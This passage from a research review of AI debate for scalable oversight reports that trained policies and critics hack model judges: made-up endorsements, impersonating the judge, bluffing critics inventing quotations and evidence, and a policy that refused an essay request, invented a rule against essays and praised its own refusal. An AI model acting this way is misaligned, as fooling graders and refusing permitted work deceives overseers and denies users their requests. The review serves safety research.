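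In one late example, the problem describes a boss who puts nine numbered letters on top of a secretary's pile, in order, during the day. The secretary always types the top letter. Letter 8 was typed before lunch, and the task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. The policy answered 128 because it assumed that letter 9 is always typed next. But letter 9 may also have been typed before lunch, or it may arrive after the secretary has typed some of the others, so the correct count is 704. The policy then added a series of made-up endorsements, and the judge accepted the answer.

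With debate, the late-stage proposer still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed, but didn't use the other tricks. In one debate, the proposer based its answer for the minimum of an expression on a value that no set of positive numbers could produce. The critic pointed this out in a few sentences, and the judge checked the algebra and rejected the answer. In another, the critic accused a correct solution about logarithms of contradicting itself, and the judge worked through the steps and dismissed the objection. The team selected these examples of how debate can work, so they don't measure how often it does.

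Some of the debate policy's apparent resistance to hacking could just be slower training. To keep the two-player training stable, the team cut the learning rate to a quarter of the baseline's, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer, so each step tended to change the policy less. One check suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. The team matched proposers from one stage of training against critics from slightly earlier and later stages. Both roles improved at first, but the critic's progress faded after roughly 25% of the training and the proposer's after about 40%, around the time that accuracy levelled off. If debate had only slowed training, both should still have been improving. A direct-grading run at the lower learning rate would be a cleaner test.

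These cross-matches also showed no clear sign of the cycle between honesty and lying that Irving and colleagues had worried about.

The choice of task probably made reward hacking milder too. Under Zhou's limit, a judge can overrate a policy by at most 27 points if the policy gets 73% of answers right. Tasks that models usually get wrong would leave much more room for hacking, and nobody has yet shown that debate would hold up as well on them.

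### A weaker judge and an extra reply

Debate is supposed to help a judge that couldn't do the task alone, so Kenton and colleagues repeated the comparison with a weaker judge. They turned off its private reasoning and limited its verdicts to fewer than fifty words, so it had little chance of solving the problems itself. Direct grading failed faster with this judge than with the normal one. A critique slowed the decline, and adding a rebuttal from the proposer slowed it further. With the rebuttal, the policy became almost as accurate as it had with the normal judge and a single critique. In preliminary tests, the normal judge gained nothing from the rebuttal, apparently because one critique was enough to keep its verdicts stable.

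This is some of the best evidence that debate can make up for a weak judge, but the transcripts are less encouraging. The critic relied mostly on bluffs, such as inventing quotations from the solution or claiming that the proposer had misread the problem. Its valid objections were mainly about copying errors. The proposer responded similarly, with capital letters and accusations. The judge focused more on the mathematics when it saw a rebuttal, but training did not produce the behaviour the team had hoped for in either debater.

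Kenton and colleagues say that reward hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy. Wang tested a version of this claim and found that the judge's quality seemed to matter more than its lead over the policy. Across 12 pairings, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones were generally fooled less. In two comparisons planned in advance, the judge with the larger lead over its policy was fooled sooner. But 12 pairings are too few to separate the two explanations with confidence, and in 11 of them the judge was at least as large as the policy. If Wang is right, developers should worry more about the judge's quality than about how far it trails the policy.

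### Debaters told to mislead

In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues instructed the proposer to give wrong but convincing answers. At first it did so, though it sometimes mentioned the instruction in its answer. After training, it ignored the instruction and solved the problems, and its peak accuracy was about the same as without the instruction.

This shows that rewards can override a prompt, but it supports debate only modestly, because direct grading also overrode the instruction. Under direct grading, though, the policy then hacked the judge, as before. With the handicapped judge, the team also told the critic to always argue for the wrong verdict. The proposer still reached roughly its usual peak accuracy, but the judge's verdicts got worse because the critic kept inventing errors and the judge kept accepting them.

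The team calls this a relatively mild test. A bad goal learned through training may persist more strongly than an instruction to behave badly. Also, the proposer's simplest way to win in this experiment was to solve the problem honestly.

### Cheaper remedies

The DeepMind team tried two ways of making direct grading harder to hack without adding an opponent, and both did worse than ordinary direct grading. In the first, the judge compared two solutions and picked the better one, because a correct solution was expected to make a wrong one look less convincing. The policy hacked this judge even faster, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness. In the second, the policy had to write its solution in short numbered steps that would be easy to check. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly, possibly because the policy learned to improve the format instead of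 the mathematics.

Preliminary runs with a frozen critic did no better than direct grading either, and some did worse. The team concludes that training the critic alongside the proposer is essential. That would be an important result, since a frozen critic reduces debate to a more elaborate grader. But the paper describes these runs, and others that allowed draws, in much less detail than the main comparison.

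Zhou found a more promising remedy that needs no critic, which is to make the judge commit to its own answer before using the policy's. The judge then accepted about 1% of wrong answers, compared with 72% when it saw the answer and was told to recompute the solution. A judge that solved the problem separately also became no easier to fool when it was used as the training reward. Adding judges from other model families had helped much less. Even when judges from three families all had to agree, they accepted 55% of the wrong answers that training had produced.

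For grade-school problems, this remedy looks simpler and better than debate, but the judge has to be able to solve the problem. Zhou shows that the rate at which such a judge accepts wrong answers can't exceed its own error rate on those problems. DeepMind's judge fails on about a third of the competition problems, and presumably on more of the ones the policy gets wrong. It would also reject correct answers that it couldn't reach itself, so training would pull a strong policy towards the judge's mistakes. The remedy suits a judge that is capable but easily misled. Debate is meant for judges that can't do the task, though DeepMind's normal judge was somewhere in between. It would be useful to compare the two methods on the same problems.

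### When the critic hacks the judge

The DeepMind result depends on limiting the length of critiques. In early runs without a limit, critiques grew longer, their length swayed the judge, and the critic won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy collapsed. They then capped critiques at 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty that grew the further a critique went over, and training became stable. The three limits gave similar results, though at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. The team thinks hacking the judge is probably the default outcome of debate training unless something restrains the players.

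The critic has an advantage because it sees the answer before it writes and can tailor its attack, while the proposer has to prepare for every possible objection. Kenton and colleagues think this is partly good, because it pushes the proposer to write solutions that are hard to attack. But the critic also became less fair during training. Early on it often conceded that a solution was correct, and by the end it rarely did, even when its prompt told it to put the truth before winning. It learned to point out steps that the proposer had skipped, which was useful, but also to quibble about ambiguous wording, which sometimes won it one or two votes out of eight.

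A word limit is a crude fix. It works here because this judge is biased toward length, but another judge might have a different weakness. The limit also restricts honest critics, since a subtle error in a long proof may take more than 150 words to explain. On a task such as reviewing a large program, it could rule out the most valuable objections.

Part of the difficulty may lie with the judge. In a side experiment, the team trained only the critic and used the true answers to set its reward. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, perhaps because the judge was hard to sway or its votes were too noisy to learn from. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), a theoretical paper, proves that learning through debate can be brittle when the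 feedback is noisy, and that making the debaters opponents can work less well than having them cooperate.

Another way to restrain the critic is to check its objection with something more reliable than the judge's general impression. In *RLAC* (2025), a trained critic names one requirement that the answer probably fails, and an external validator checks that requirement. If the validator is sound, the critic can't win by emphasis alone. This suits claims that someone can check separately, such as whether a program crashes on a given input. It helps less with an objection such as "the argument is superficial", where the validator would have to make the same kind of judgment as the judge.

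### A second experiment, with more hacking

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time and saw the critic's hacking more clearly. They used a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model for both debaters and harder questions from a standard set of competition mathematics problems. They tested two formats, one in which the critic spoke once and another in which the proposer replied and the critic then had the last word. They compared both formats with training on the true answers and with a baseline they call consultancy, in which only the proposer speaks. Kenton and colleagues treat that baseline as equivalent to their own direct grading.

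With a weak judge, Llama 3.1 8B, both forms of debate made the proposer more accurate than consultancy did, but less accurate than training on the true answers did. With a stronger judge, the same Qwen model as the debaters, the methods showed no discernible difference. That judge already recognised correct answers almost perfectly when training began, so a critic had little to add.

Meanwhile, the judge rejected more and more correct answers. In the longer format, the weak judge's verdicts got much worse after the first 50 training steps. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. It often called the solution correct in its first turn and then denounced it in its last, when the proposer could no longer reply. The stronger judge's verdicts also got worse, but more slowly.

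Kenton and colleagues attribute some of the difference between the two studies to the difficulty of the problems. The Qwen model could already solve most of its problems, which they think is why Wells and colleagues weakened it by cutting its reasoning short. The critiques may also have contributed to the difference, since each turn could run to 768 tokens (very roughly 575 words), several times DeepMind's limit, and the critic spoke last in the longer format.

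Wells and colleagues' results are preliminary because they come from one random seed and the researchers had put more work into the debate prompts than the consultancy prompts. The experiment shows that debate can make a weak judge's rewards more useful. But accuracy rose in every run, including the consultancy runs, so the experiment can't show whether debate prevents the collapse that DeepMind saw under direct grading.

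### Whether bad critiques matter

It seems odd that the proposer kept improving while the judge's verdicts got worse. But training depends only on the differences between competing answers' scores, and those can survive when the judge becomes harsher towards everything. In this invented example, 80% of the proposer's answers are correct:

| | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts a correct answer | 90% | 30% |
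| Judge accepts a wrong answer | 50% | 5% |
| Judge's verdicts that are right | 82% | 43% |
| Advantage of a correct answer | 40 points | 25 points |

Late in training, the judge is wrong more often than it is right, but correct answers still get a higher reward than wrong ones, so training favours correct answers. The judge would be useless, however, for deciding whether to trust a particular answer.

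This supports Kenton and colleagues' view that bad critiques matter little if developers deploy only the proposer's first answer. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as hard as possible regardless of the facts.

This argument no longer holds if the critic gets so good at bluffing that the judge rejects correct and wrong answers alike, because the proposer then has nothing to learn from. Something like this presumably happened in DeepMind's runs without a word limit, where accuracy collapsed. A developer without the true answers might not notice in time. It would be a warning sign if the proposer lost nearly every debate, but if it lost half, the developer couldn't tell from the loss rate whether the critic was honest or bluffing well.

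Because the proposer and critic share weights, rewarding the critic for misleading the judge might also make the model less honest in other roles. Dropping the critic after training only means no longer prompting the model to criticise. The deployed model still spent about half of its training learning to win with exaggeration and, with the weaker judge, with invented evidence. Kenton and colleagues want debate mainly because they fear that a model rewarded for cheating on some tasks will become more willing to cheat in general, and the same reasoning applies to rewarding a misleading critic. They measured the accuracy of the proposer's final answers, which would not reveal a loss of honesty in other roles. Training the critic as a separate model would reduce the risk but double the memory needed for the weights.

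Bad critiques also matter if developers want to use debate after training. Kenton and colleagues suggest occasionally running full debates on a deployed model to catch undesirable behaviour. This requires correct verdicts on individual answers, and a judge that has learned to accept false accusations would raise constant false alarms.

### What debate training costs

Slower learning was a bigger drawback of debate in DeepMind's experiment than the critique added to every answer. The proposer needed more steps to reach its peak with the lower learning rate and the divided batches. Sharing one set of weights saves memory, but the two roles may interfere with each other's learning. Kenton and colleagues also mention the extra software and the general difficulty of keeping a two-player game balanced, which takes researchers' time as well as computing power.

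The absolute cost can be small. Wells and colleagues estimated that a training step with 512 debates costs about $2.50, or half a cent per debate, and that 100 steps cost $250. At that price, generating and training on all the debates in the imagined 1,000-step run would cost about $2,500, compared with about $3 million to have people judge them. The cost would be much higher with frontier models, or on tasks where a single attempt takes millions of tokens.

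The sceptic needs to see debate compared with direct grading that uses the same total computing power, because a developer could use the critic's share for a larger judge or longer deliberation before each verdict. Wang's results suggest that a better judge would help, since within a model family the larger judges were fooled less. But even the 7-billion-parameter judge in that study, which was several times the size of the policies it graded, ended up accepting about half of their wrong answers.

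## Whether the opposition matters or one critique would do

In DeepMind's experiment, debate held up under training better than direct grading did, but the contest between the two models may not be the reason. An opponent also adds computation, a second opinion on the question and a written criticism of the answer, all of which a developer can get without training two models against each other.

| Possible cause | What it adds | Comparison that isolates it |
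|---|---|---|
| More computation | Longer reasoning or more votes from the same models | Direct grading with and without the extra computation |
| A second opinion | Another model's view of the question, formed without reading the answer | A second opinion against the same amount of extra computation |
| A critique of this answer | Specific objections that the judge can check | A prompted critic against an equally costly second opinion |
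| A critic trained to win | Objections that adapt to the policy and the judge | A trained critic against a prompted one, before the same judge |

DeepMind's main comparison changes all four at once. Elasky and colleagues ran a small test of second opinions, using a two-consultant control, and found no reliable gain.

### Selection as a stand-in for training

In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026), Arcadia Alignment tried to separate the effect of having a critic from the effect of optimising that critic. To avoid the expense of training, the team used *best-of-N selection*, in which a model writes several answers and the program keeps the one the judge scores highest. Like training, this favours answers the judge scores highly, but it leaves the model's weights unchanged. Reward hacking occurs if the judge's scores rise and accuracy falls as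 the program chooses from more answers.

The team generates one large pool of N answers and ranks them by score, with rank 1 the lowest. If the program draws n answers from the pool, allowing repeats, and keeps the best, the chance that it keeps the answer with rank r is

(r / N)ⁿ − ((r − 1) / N)ⁿ

The first term is the chance that no draw ranks above that answer, and the second is the chance that every draw ranks below it. One pool is therefore enough to calculate the result for any n without calling the model again.

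With a critic, the selection is nested. The program first picks the critique that most lowers the judge's score for each answer, then picks the answer that scores best after its critiques. Here is an example with invented scores, three answers and two critiques of each:

| | Correct answer | Wrong answer, obvious flaw | Wrong answer, hidden flaw | Chance of keeping the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
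| Judge's score without a critique | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 4% |
| Score after the milder critique | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.80 | |
| Score after the harsher critique | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | |
| Average over both critiques | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 26% |
| Best-of-two critic | 0.525 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 70% |

A best-of-two critic uses the harsher critique unless both draws are the milder one, so it uses the harsher one three times in four. The last column assumes the program keeps the best of three draws. Picking at random would give the correct answer 33% of the time. Selecting on the judge's score alone cuts that to 4%, because the judge ranks the correct answer last. An ordinary critic exposes the obvious flaw, and a critic that looks for its strongest objection also exposes the hidden one.

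### What happened when the critic tried harder

In this example, optimising the critic matters even more than having one, but Arcadia Alignment found otherwise. Its main experiments used Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 for both debaters and a weaker open model, Qwen3.6-35B, as the judge. The 28 questions came from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems; ARC-AGI-1, an earlier version of the grid puzzles that Elasky and colleagues used; and miniF2F, a set of theorems to prove in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the proof. The team picked questions that Sonnet answered correctly in some of its attempts, but no more than 60% of them.

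For each question, Sonnet wrote 50 answers, 50 critiques of each answer and 20 rebuttals to each critique. That took about 52,500 calls and cost roughly $500 per question. The judge replied only "yes" or "no", and its score was the probability it gave to "yes" divided by the total it gave to both words.

Selecting more strongly for the judge's score alone made answers to the programming problems less accurate, but it raised accuracy on the puzzles by about 20 percentage points. Adding a prompted critic reduced the reward hacking on the programming problems and the Lean proofs. The judge approved fewer answers, and more of the selected answers were correct.

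Optimising the critic then made almost no difference to accuracy on any of the three sets. Adding a rebuttal from the proposer helped with programming and puzzles, but optimising the rebuttal added little. On Lean proofs, the rebuttal lowered accuracy while raising the proposer's win rate, presumably because the judge believed confident defences of broken proofs.

To check whether debate helped merely by using more text, the team gave the proposer extra thinking tokens, as many as the longest critique and rebuttal combined. The extra thinking improved answers on every type of task. Debate still did better on programming and puzzles, which is evidence that computation isn't the whole explanation, but extra thinking did better on Lean proofs. The control is slightly imperfect because the extra tokens went to the proposer and not to the judge. On the programming problems, the team also let the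 judge reason before its verdict and sampled it eight times. This improved direct grading, but the critique and rebuttal still helped more than the judge's own reasoning.

The finding that optimising the critic brought no benefit is less firm. The experiment used so few questions that its estimates are noisy, and they get noisier as selection concentrates on a handful of critiques, so it could easily have missed a small benefit. In many cases the prompted critic had already brought accuracy close to its ceiling. Another 30 questions, chosen at random from those Sonnet sometimes got right, showed the same general pattern.

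The average also hides differences between problems. Optimising the critic helped on five of the ten programming problems, mainly where a stronger critique included a case in which the program failed. It made things worse on another problem, where even the best critique included no such case.

One of the five concerns the average number of random moves needed to visit every point of a star-shaped network. The proposer had guessed a formula from the sample case. A weak critique gave 6 as the answer for the smallest star, which has two arms. The formula also gave 6, and the judge was left 59% in favour of the proposer. The strongest critique used the same star as a counterexample, giving the answer as 4, and the judge's score fell to zero. The true answer is 5, because it takes one move to reach the first tip, one to return to the centre, and an average of three more to reach the other tip.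 The formula was therefore wrong, but so was the critique's answer of 4. Selecting critiques by their effect on this judge rewarded giving a definite number, whether or not it was correct.

### Averaging critiques instead of choosing the worst

A follow-up comment on the post compares two ways of using extra critiques. In the first, the judge scores an answer after each of several ordinary critiques, and the program averages the scores. In the second, the program keeps only the most damaging critique. According to the comment, averaging had a large effect, while choosing the most damaging critique had a minimal effect, except on programming problems with rebuttals.

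In Arcadia Alignment's comparisons, the "unoptimised" critic's score for each answer was an average over the answer's whole pool of 50 critiques, which is a much steadier signal than one critique. The experiment therefore suggests that ordinary critiques can replace an optimised critic, but not that one critique per answer would be enough.

The debaters also could not reason privately before writing. A critic had to start listing flaws before it had checked them, and it sometimes withdrew several before reaching a real one, which gave the judge reason to distrust it by then. If a critic could reason first, it might gain more from optimisation, or optimisation might be unnecessary.

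### Why untrained critics failed at DeepMind

Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about training the critic, because their frozen critics did no better than direct grading. The two results conflict less than they seem, since selection is much weaker than reinforcement learning.

Best-of-20 selection can make an answer at most 20 times as likely as it was before, so a trick that a policy tries in one answer out of 10,000 can rise to one in 500 at most. Training has no such limit, and at DeepMind the policy trained by direct grading came to impersonate the judge or an opponent in nearly all of its answers. A frozen critic may work well on the answers a model writes today but fail once the model has learned, over thousands of attempts, what the critic misses. The Arcadia team similarly suggests that optimising the critic might start to help only once the proposer has learned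 to exploit the prompted one.

Selection also treats every question separately, whereas a trained policy can carry a trick from one question to the next. Kenton and colleagues found evidence that this matters by comparing rewards on the training problems with rewards on problems the policy hadn't seen. When they trained on the true answers, the reward was much higher on the training problems, and the gap widened when they used only a fifth of the data. The gap was small when they trained on the judge's verdicts. Their explanation is that a trick that fools the judge tends to work on any problem, while mathematical skill is more specific. If so, a trained policy could exploit a frozen critic's blind spots on every question, and selection on 28 separate questions would never show it.

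The judges also differed, though this is probably not the main explanation. Arcadia's judge answered in one word, so a critique supplied reasoning that the judge had no room to do itself. DeepMind's judge could write thousands of words per verdict, so an untrained critic could add less. But Arcadia's conclusions held when its judge was allowed to reason about the programming problems.

*RLAC*, the method in which an outside validator checks the critic's objection, directly compares frozen and trained critics. In the programming experiment, each critic proposed test cases that might break the generator's program. Over three rounds of training, the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, as the generator learned to avoid its usual objections. The trained critic's share stayed above 39%. A generator learning to avoid a frozen critic's objections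 would explain DeepMind's result.

The effect on the programs was small. The generator solved 91.5% of a standard set of problems before training, 92.1% after training with the frozen critic and 93.3% after training with the trained one. The set appears to be HumanEval, which has 164 problems, so the results with the two critics differed by about two problems.

In a second task, writing short biographies, the frozen critic looked slightly better on the headline score:

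| Critic | Correct facts per biography | Incorrect facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Frozen | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Trained | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |

With the frozen critic, the generator became harder to fault partly by stating fewer facts, but with the trained critic it stated more correct facts than before.

Continuing to train the critic has some benefit, but *RLAC* rewarded its critic only when a validator confirmed the flaw. That critic adapted to the policy but had no incentive to mislead a judge, whereas a debate critic adapts to both the policy and the judge. To find out whether the rivalry itself helps, researchers could compare a critic trained to win with one that they periodically replace with a prompted copy of the latest policy. The second critic would keep pace with the policy's general ability without being trained to mislead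 the judge.

### Calls per label

The compute each scheme uses depends on how many model calls it makes to produce one label, which is the judge's reward for one answer. This count excludes the call that writes the answer. "Full debate" is Elasky and colleagues' format, in which the critic makes an opening statement and both sides then give two rounds of speeches.

| Scheme | Debater calls | Judge calls | Total | Total for 512,000 answers |
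|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct grading, one vote | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 million |
| Direct grading, eight votes | 0 | 8 | 8 | 4.1 million |
| One critique, one vote | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.0 million |
| One critique, eight votes | 1 | 8 | 9 | 4.6 million |
| Full debate, one vote | 5 | 1 | 6 | 3.1 million |
| Full debate, eight votes | 5 | 8 | 13 | 6.7 million |

A developer who already takes eight votes, as DeepMind does, needs only one extra call for a critique. Training the critic to oppose the proposer takes more. About half of DeepMind's training batch went into critiques, so each answer that trained the proposer came with roughly one further debate that trained the critic. That raises the number of calls per useful label from 9 to about 18, so the opposition accounts for most of the extra calls.

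Model calls also vary greatly in size. Early in DeepMind's training, the judge wrote eight 3,000-word verdicts per answer, or 24,000 words in total. A 100-word critique adds little to that unless the critic also reasons privately at great length. In Arcadia Alignment's setup, the critique was the larger expense. Judging cost about $3 per question and debating $500, so one critique cost as much as well over a hundred one-word verdicts. When judging is that cheap, a fair test would compare the critic with a much better judge.

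### More votes and more judges

Taking more votes from the same judge can't explain debate's resistance to hacking. Extra votes reduce random errors but not a judge's consistent mistakes, and DeepMind's direct-grading baseline already used eight votes and still collapsed.

Different judges might do better, because a trick that works on one might fail on another. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how different they really are. Nine models from seven families labelled pairs of sentences, saying for example whether the second followed from the first or contradicted it. The majority view of 100 people set the correct label. Kohli then estimated how many independent judges the panel was worth:

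effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × c)

Here k is the number of judges and c is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the result is about 2.2. Adding judges of the same kind could not raise it above 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6.

On the main set of 1,000 items, the panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two other sets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. Some of the answers counted as wrong may be reasonable readings, since Kohli deliberately included sentences that people disagree about. But the number of effective votes was about the same on a benchmark where judges choose between answers, which is closer to what a grader does in training.

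*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) tested the idea in training. A small model was trained on school mathematics, with a reward based on the probability that an evaluator would answer "yes" when asked if the solution was correct. With one evaluator, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed while the reward kept climbing. Averaging four evaluators (the model itself and three frozen models from other developers) made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed. The model had learned to produce stock phrases and patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators would accept as correct.

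The researchers had much more success with a different remedy, showing the evaluator the true answer to a small share of the training questions. Accuracy stayed stable when they did this for 10% of questions and fell only slightly at 1%. The policy had no way to distinguish these questions, so it couldn't learn to mislead the evaluator only on the others. If people can work out trustworthy answers to even 1% of questions, this safeguard may take fewer resources than training an opponent. But it has been shown only on simple arithmetic problems, and debate is meant for tasks where even that 1% would be hard to get right.

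### Discussion against voting

Research on debate without a judge, in which copies of a model discuss a question at run time, offers more tests of second opinions with equal compute. The results are mostly discouraging. In *Debate or Vote* (2025), a single copy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 72.1% over seven benchmarks, and a majority vote among independent copies averaged 76.9%. Voting alone accounted for most of the gain that earlier work had credited to discussion.

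*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) matched the budgets exactly, comparing a three-round discussion among three small models with a vote over nine independent answers. Discussion beat a single model by 3.3 to 6.6 points on three of the tasks. It had no advantage over the vote on any task, and was 2.3 points worse on common-sense questions. Nearly all of the benefit of discussion came from the first exchange. Later speeches also added little in Elasky and colleagues' debates.

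Even the gain from revising an answer may not need another model. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compared models that revised their answers after reading others' with models that revised alone. On a hard set of general-knowledge questions, revising alone did as well or better for all three models tested. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found a slight average advantage for discussion over voting, but many of the wins and losses cancelled out. One exception is *MADIAVE* (2025), where models inferred unstated product attributes. Discussion scored 87.9%, and a majority vote over the same ten calls scored 86.7%.

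*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) sets out two theoretical accounts that help explain the mixed record. In one, interchangeable agents update on one another's answers, and discussion leaves their expected accuracy unchanged. In the other, discussion can beat the initial vote, but only under particular conditions.

Unlike the proposer, a critic looks for flaws in an existing answer. A failing test case gives the judge something to check that a different answer from another copy of the model would not. The weak results for discussion therefore make it unlikely that debate's benefit comes from a second opinion, but they don't weaken the case for a critique.

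### Graders that reason, and graders with rubrics

The strongest alternative to a critic is a judge that reasons for longer. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested such judges on general requests that have no answer key in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained small Qwen judges to imitate the scores of a larger model, gpt-oss-120b. They then trained policies against the small judges and had the larger model score the policies' responses.

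Judges that scored answers without reasoning failed at every size up to 14 billion parameters. The policies earned almost perfect scores from their own judge while their scores from the larger model fell, and using a bigger judge only delayed this. Judges given *rubrics*, lists of criteria that the larger model wrote for each request, agreed with that model more often on a fixed set of answers, but the policies hacked those judges too.

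Policies trained with judges that reasoned first scored highly with the larger model as well, and more reasoning gave better results. But when Liu and colleagues read the outputs, they found that one policy was tricking the judges. Asked for a 350-word essay on habits for success, it refused, invented a rule against writing essays, and added a note praising its own refusal. The team inspected more than 100 of its outputs, and all of them used this strategy. The strategy fooled the larger model even after the researchers rewrote the prompt to warn against it. It also fooled GPT-4.1, which preferred the policy's creative writing to a Gemini model's about 90% of the time on a public benchmark.

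Upgrading to a reasoning judge also takes a lot of computing power. Liu and colleagues used 32 graphics processors to train each policy and another 32 to run its judge. With the same hardware, a developer could probably run both a critic and a simpler judge.

A critic might have caught this trick, because an invented rule is easy to point out. DeepMind's policy did not learn to impersonate the judge when it faced a trained critic, but it was working on mathematics problems. On open-ended requests, a critic would help only if the judge believed it over a policy that had learned to write convincing rules, and the critic could invent rules too. Nobody has yet compared training policies on such requests with a critic to training them with a reasoning judge that uses the same amount of compute.

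## What is lost when no person judges

Liu and colleagues read the policy's outputs themselves and discovered the invented rule that had fooled their model judges. Debate was supposed to have a person do this kind of checking routinely, and some researchers regard the human verdict as the main reason to trust the method. If they are right, debate judged by a model could improve the reward but lose much of what made debate attractive.

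### Why the human verdict mattered

In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman, who co-wrote Michael and colleagues' study of debates between people, described human supervision as the source of trust. He hoped people could trace any system's answer they relied on back to something a person had fully understood. "We're not deferring much to the model itself," he said. UK AISI's safety case starts from the related worry that people may become unable to judge very capable systems efficiently, which would make human feedback hard to use. Debate is a proposal for keeping that feedback usable.

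Suppose a model reports that a contract is safe to sign, and a critic objects that clause 14 lets the supplier raise the price at will. A person can check the objection by reading clause 14, without trusting either model. If another model judges the objection instead, the person has to trust that model, and the reasons for trusting it must come from outside the debate, such as tests on contracts that lawyers had already checked. People then still use their own judgment to choose and test the judge, but no longer to reach each verdict.

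The person in this example still has to trust the models. Clause 14 may not be the worst clause in the contract, so they rely on the critic to have raised the most important objection. Supporters of a model judge can fairly say that human and model judging both require trust in models, to different degrees.

### Training a judge to match people

One way to keep a link to human judgment is to have people judge a sample of debates and tune a model to reproduce their verdicts. Arnesen and colleagues used such a judge, and members of DeepMind's debate team said in 2024 that they were training their own judges to be better proxies for people. This preserves human standards in the cases the sample covers, including standards that are hard to write down. If people consistently forgive clumsy wording but not a missing safety check, the judge can learn that from their verdicts.

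The judge can also learn to give the right verdicts for the wrong reasons. Suppose people reject an answer whenever the critic finds a real error, and in the sample those critics also happen to write more. A judge that looks for errors and a judge that counts words would both match the human verdicts. But once critics learn to write long attacks on correct answers, the judge that counts words would reject those answers. Developers can test for this in advance by padding a critique without changing its content and checking whether the verdict changes.

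A judge model tuned on human verdicts is also only worth having if those verdicts are good. Debate is meant for questions that people can't answer well alone, so its supporters need evidence that people judge such questions better after reading a debate. Experiments with human judges therefore matter even if a developer plans to use a model for every verdict in training.

### People as rule-writers and auditors

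Kenton and colleagues would instead have people write the rules, audit the results and revise the protocol. For example, they added a word limit on critiques after early runs went wrong. But they knew accuracy had collapsed because they had the true answers. On a task without known answers, auditors would have only the transcripts and their own opinion of them.

Written rules preserve people's stated standards, but a model may apply them differently from the people who wrote them. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared specialised scoring models with general language models on work that people had already graded against written criteria. The two kinds of judge agreed with each other more than with the human labels. Both tended to give lower grades than the human raters, even when the instructions told the language models to pay attention to the scope of each criterion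 and to words such as "not". The human raters may have followed unwritten conventions, or the models may have tended to avoid top marks, and the data couldn't separate these explanations. Either way, a developer who had the written rules but no human grades would not have known that the models were stricter than people.

An audit can reveal that kind of difference, but how well it does so depends on the auditor's accuracy. Suppose a judge model is right about 90% of debates and an auditor about 70%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on about 34% of debates. If the judge's accuracy falls to 80%, they will disagree on about 38%. The judge's errors have doubled, but the rise in disagreement is too small to distinguish reliably from chance with two audits of 1,000 debates each. With an auditor who is right 95% of the time, disagreement would rise from 14% to 23%, which is easy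 to detect with the same number of debates.

More audits would solve the problem in this example only because it assumes that the judge's and auditor's mistakes are unrelated. If the same confident tone persuades both of them, disagreement might not rise however many debates the auditor reads. The auditor would then need more time for each debate, or evidence from outside it, such as the result of running the program or an expert's opinion. This is practical for an audit because a team could spend a day on each of 200 debates, though not on each of half a million.

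Auditors also have to stay alert. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that having an overseer doesn't make oversight reliable. They cite research in several fields suggesting that long use of automated systems weakens people's critical thinking, and they criticize developers for telling users to check an AI agent's work without giving them the means to do it. Theirs is a position paper about people supervising agents in use, so it doesn't measure how well anyone audits training. But an auditor who reads hundreds of sound verdicts in a row faces a similar risk. A developer could measure it by slipping in verdicts known to be wrong and counting how many the auditor catches.

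Human auditors can still stop a training run or change its rules, but the policy may learn from thousands of bad verdicts before anyone notices a problem.

### A comparison of human and model judges

Carro and colleagues tested whether people and models benefit equally from the same debates. People recruited online gave 507 usable judgments. The debates covered ten technical topics that most people know little about, including nuclear fusion, mirror-image molecules and images of black holes, with ten pairs of statements on each. In one pair, the true statement was that the Joint European Torus, a fusion experiment, had produced a record 59 megajoules of fusion energy, and the false one was that it had never sustained a reaction.

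Each participant first said whether they thought the technology existed. They then chose between the two specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. After reading three rounds of debate, with each speech limited to 100 words, they chose and rated again. The researchers balanced the groups so that roughly half the participants began with the wrong general belief.

In the main debate group of 92 people, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028). Nineteen people switched to the right answer and four switched away from it. In the consultancy group of 80, where participants could question the consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Consultancy still raised people's confidence by an average of 16 points, compared with 10 for debate.

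The 16-point gain in accuracy probably overstates the benefit. The main group started below the 50% that guessing would give, and a group that starts low by bad luck tends to improve anyway. Two other groups read debates in the same way before discussing them. One, with 127 people, improved from 52.0% to 63.0%, and the other, with 105, from 50.5% to 54.3%. Neither change was significant on its own. Together, the three groups went from 48% to 59%, with 58 people switching to the right answer and 25 switching away from it. A gain of about ten points is therefore a better estimate, and chance alone would still be very unlikely to produce it.

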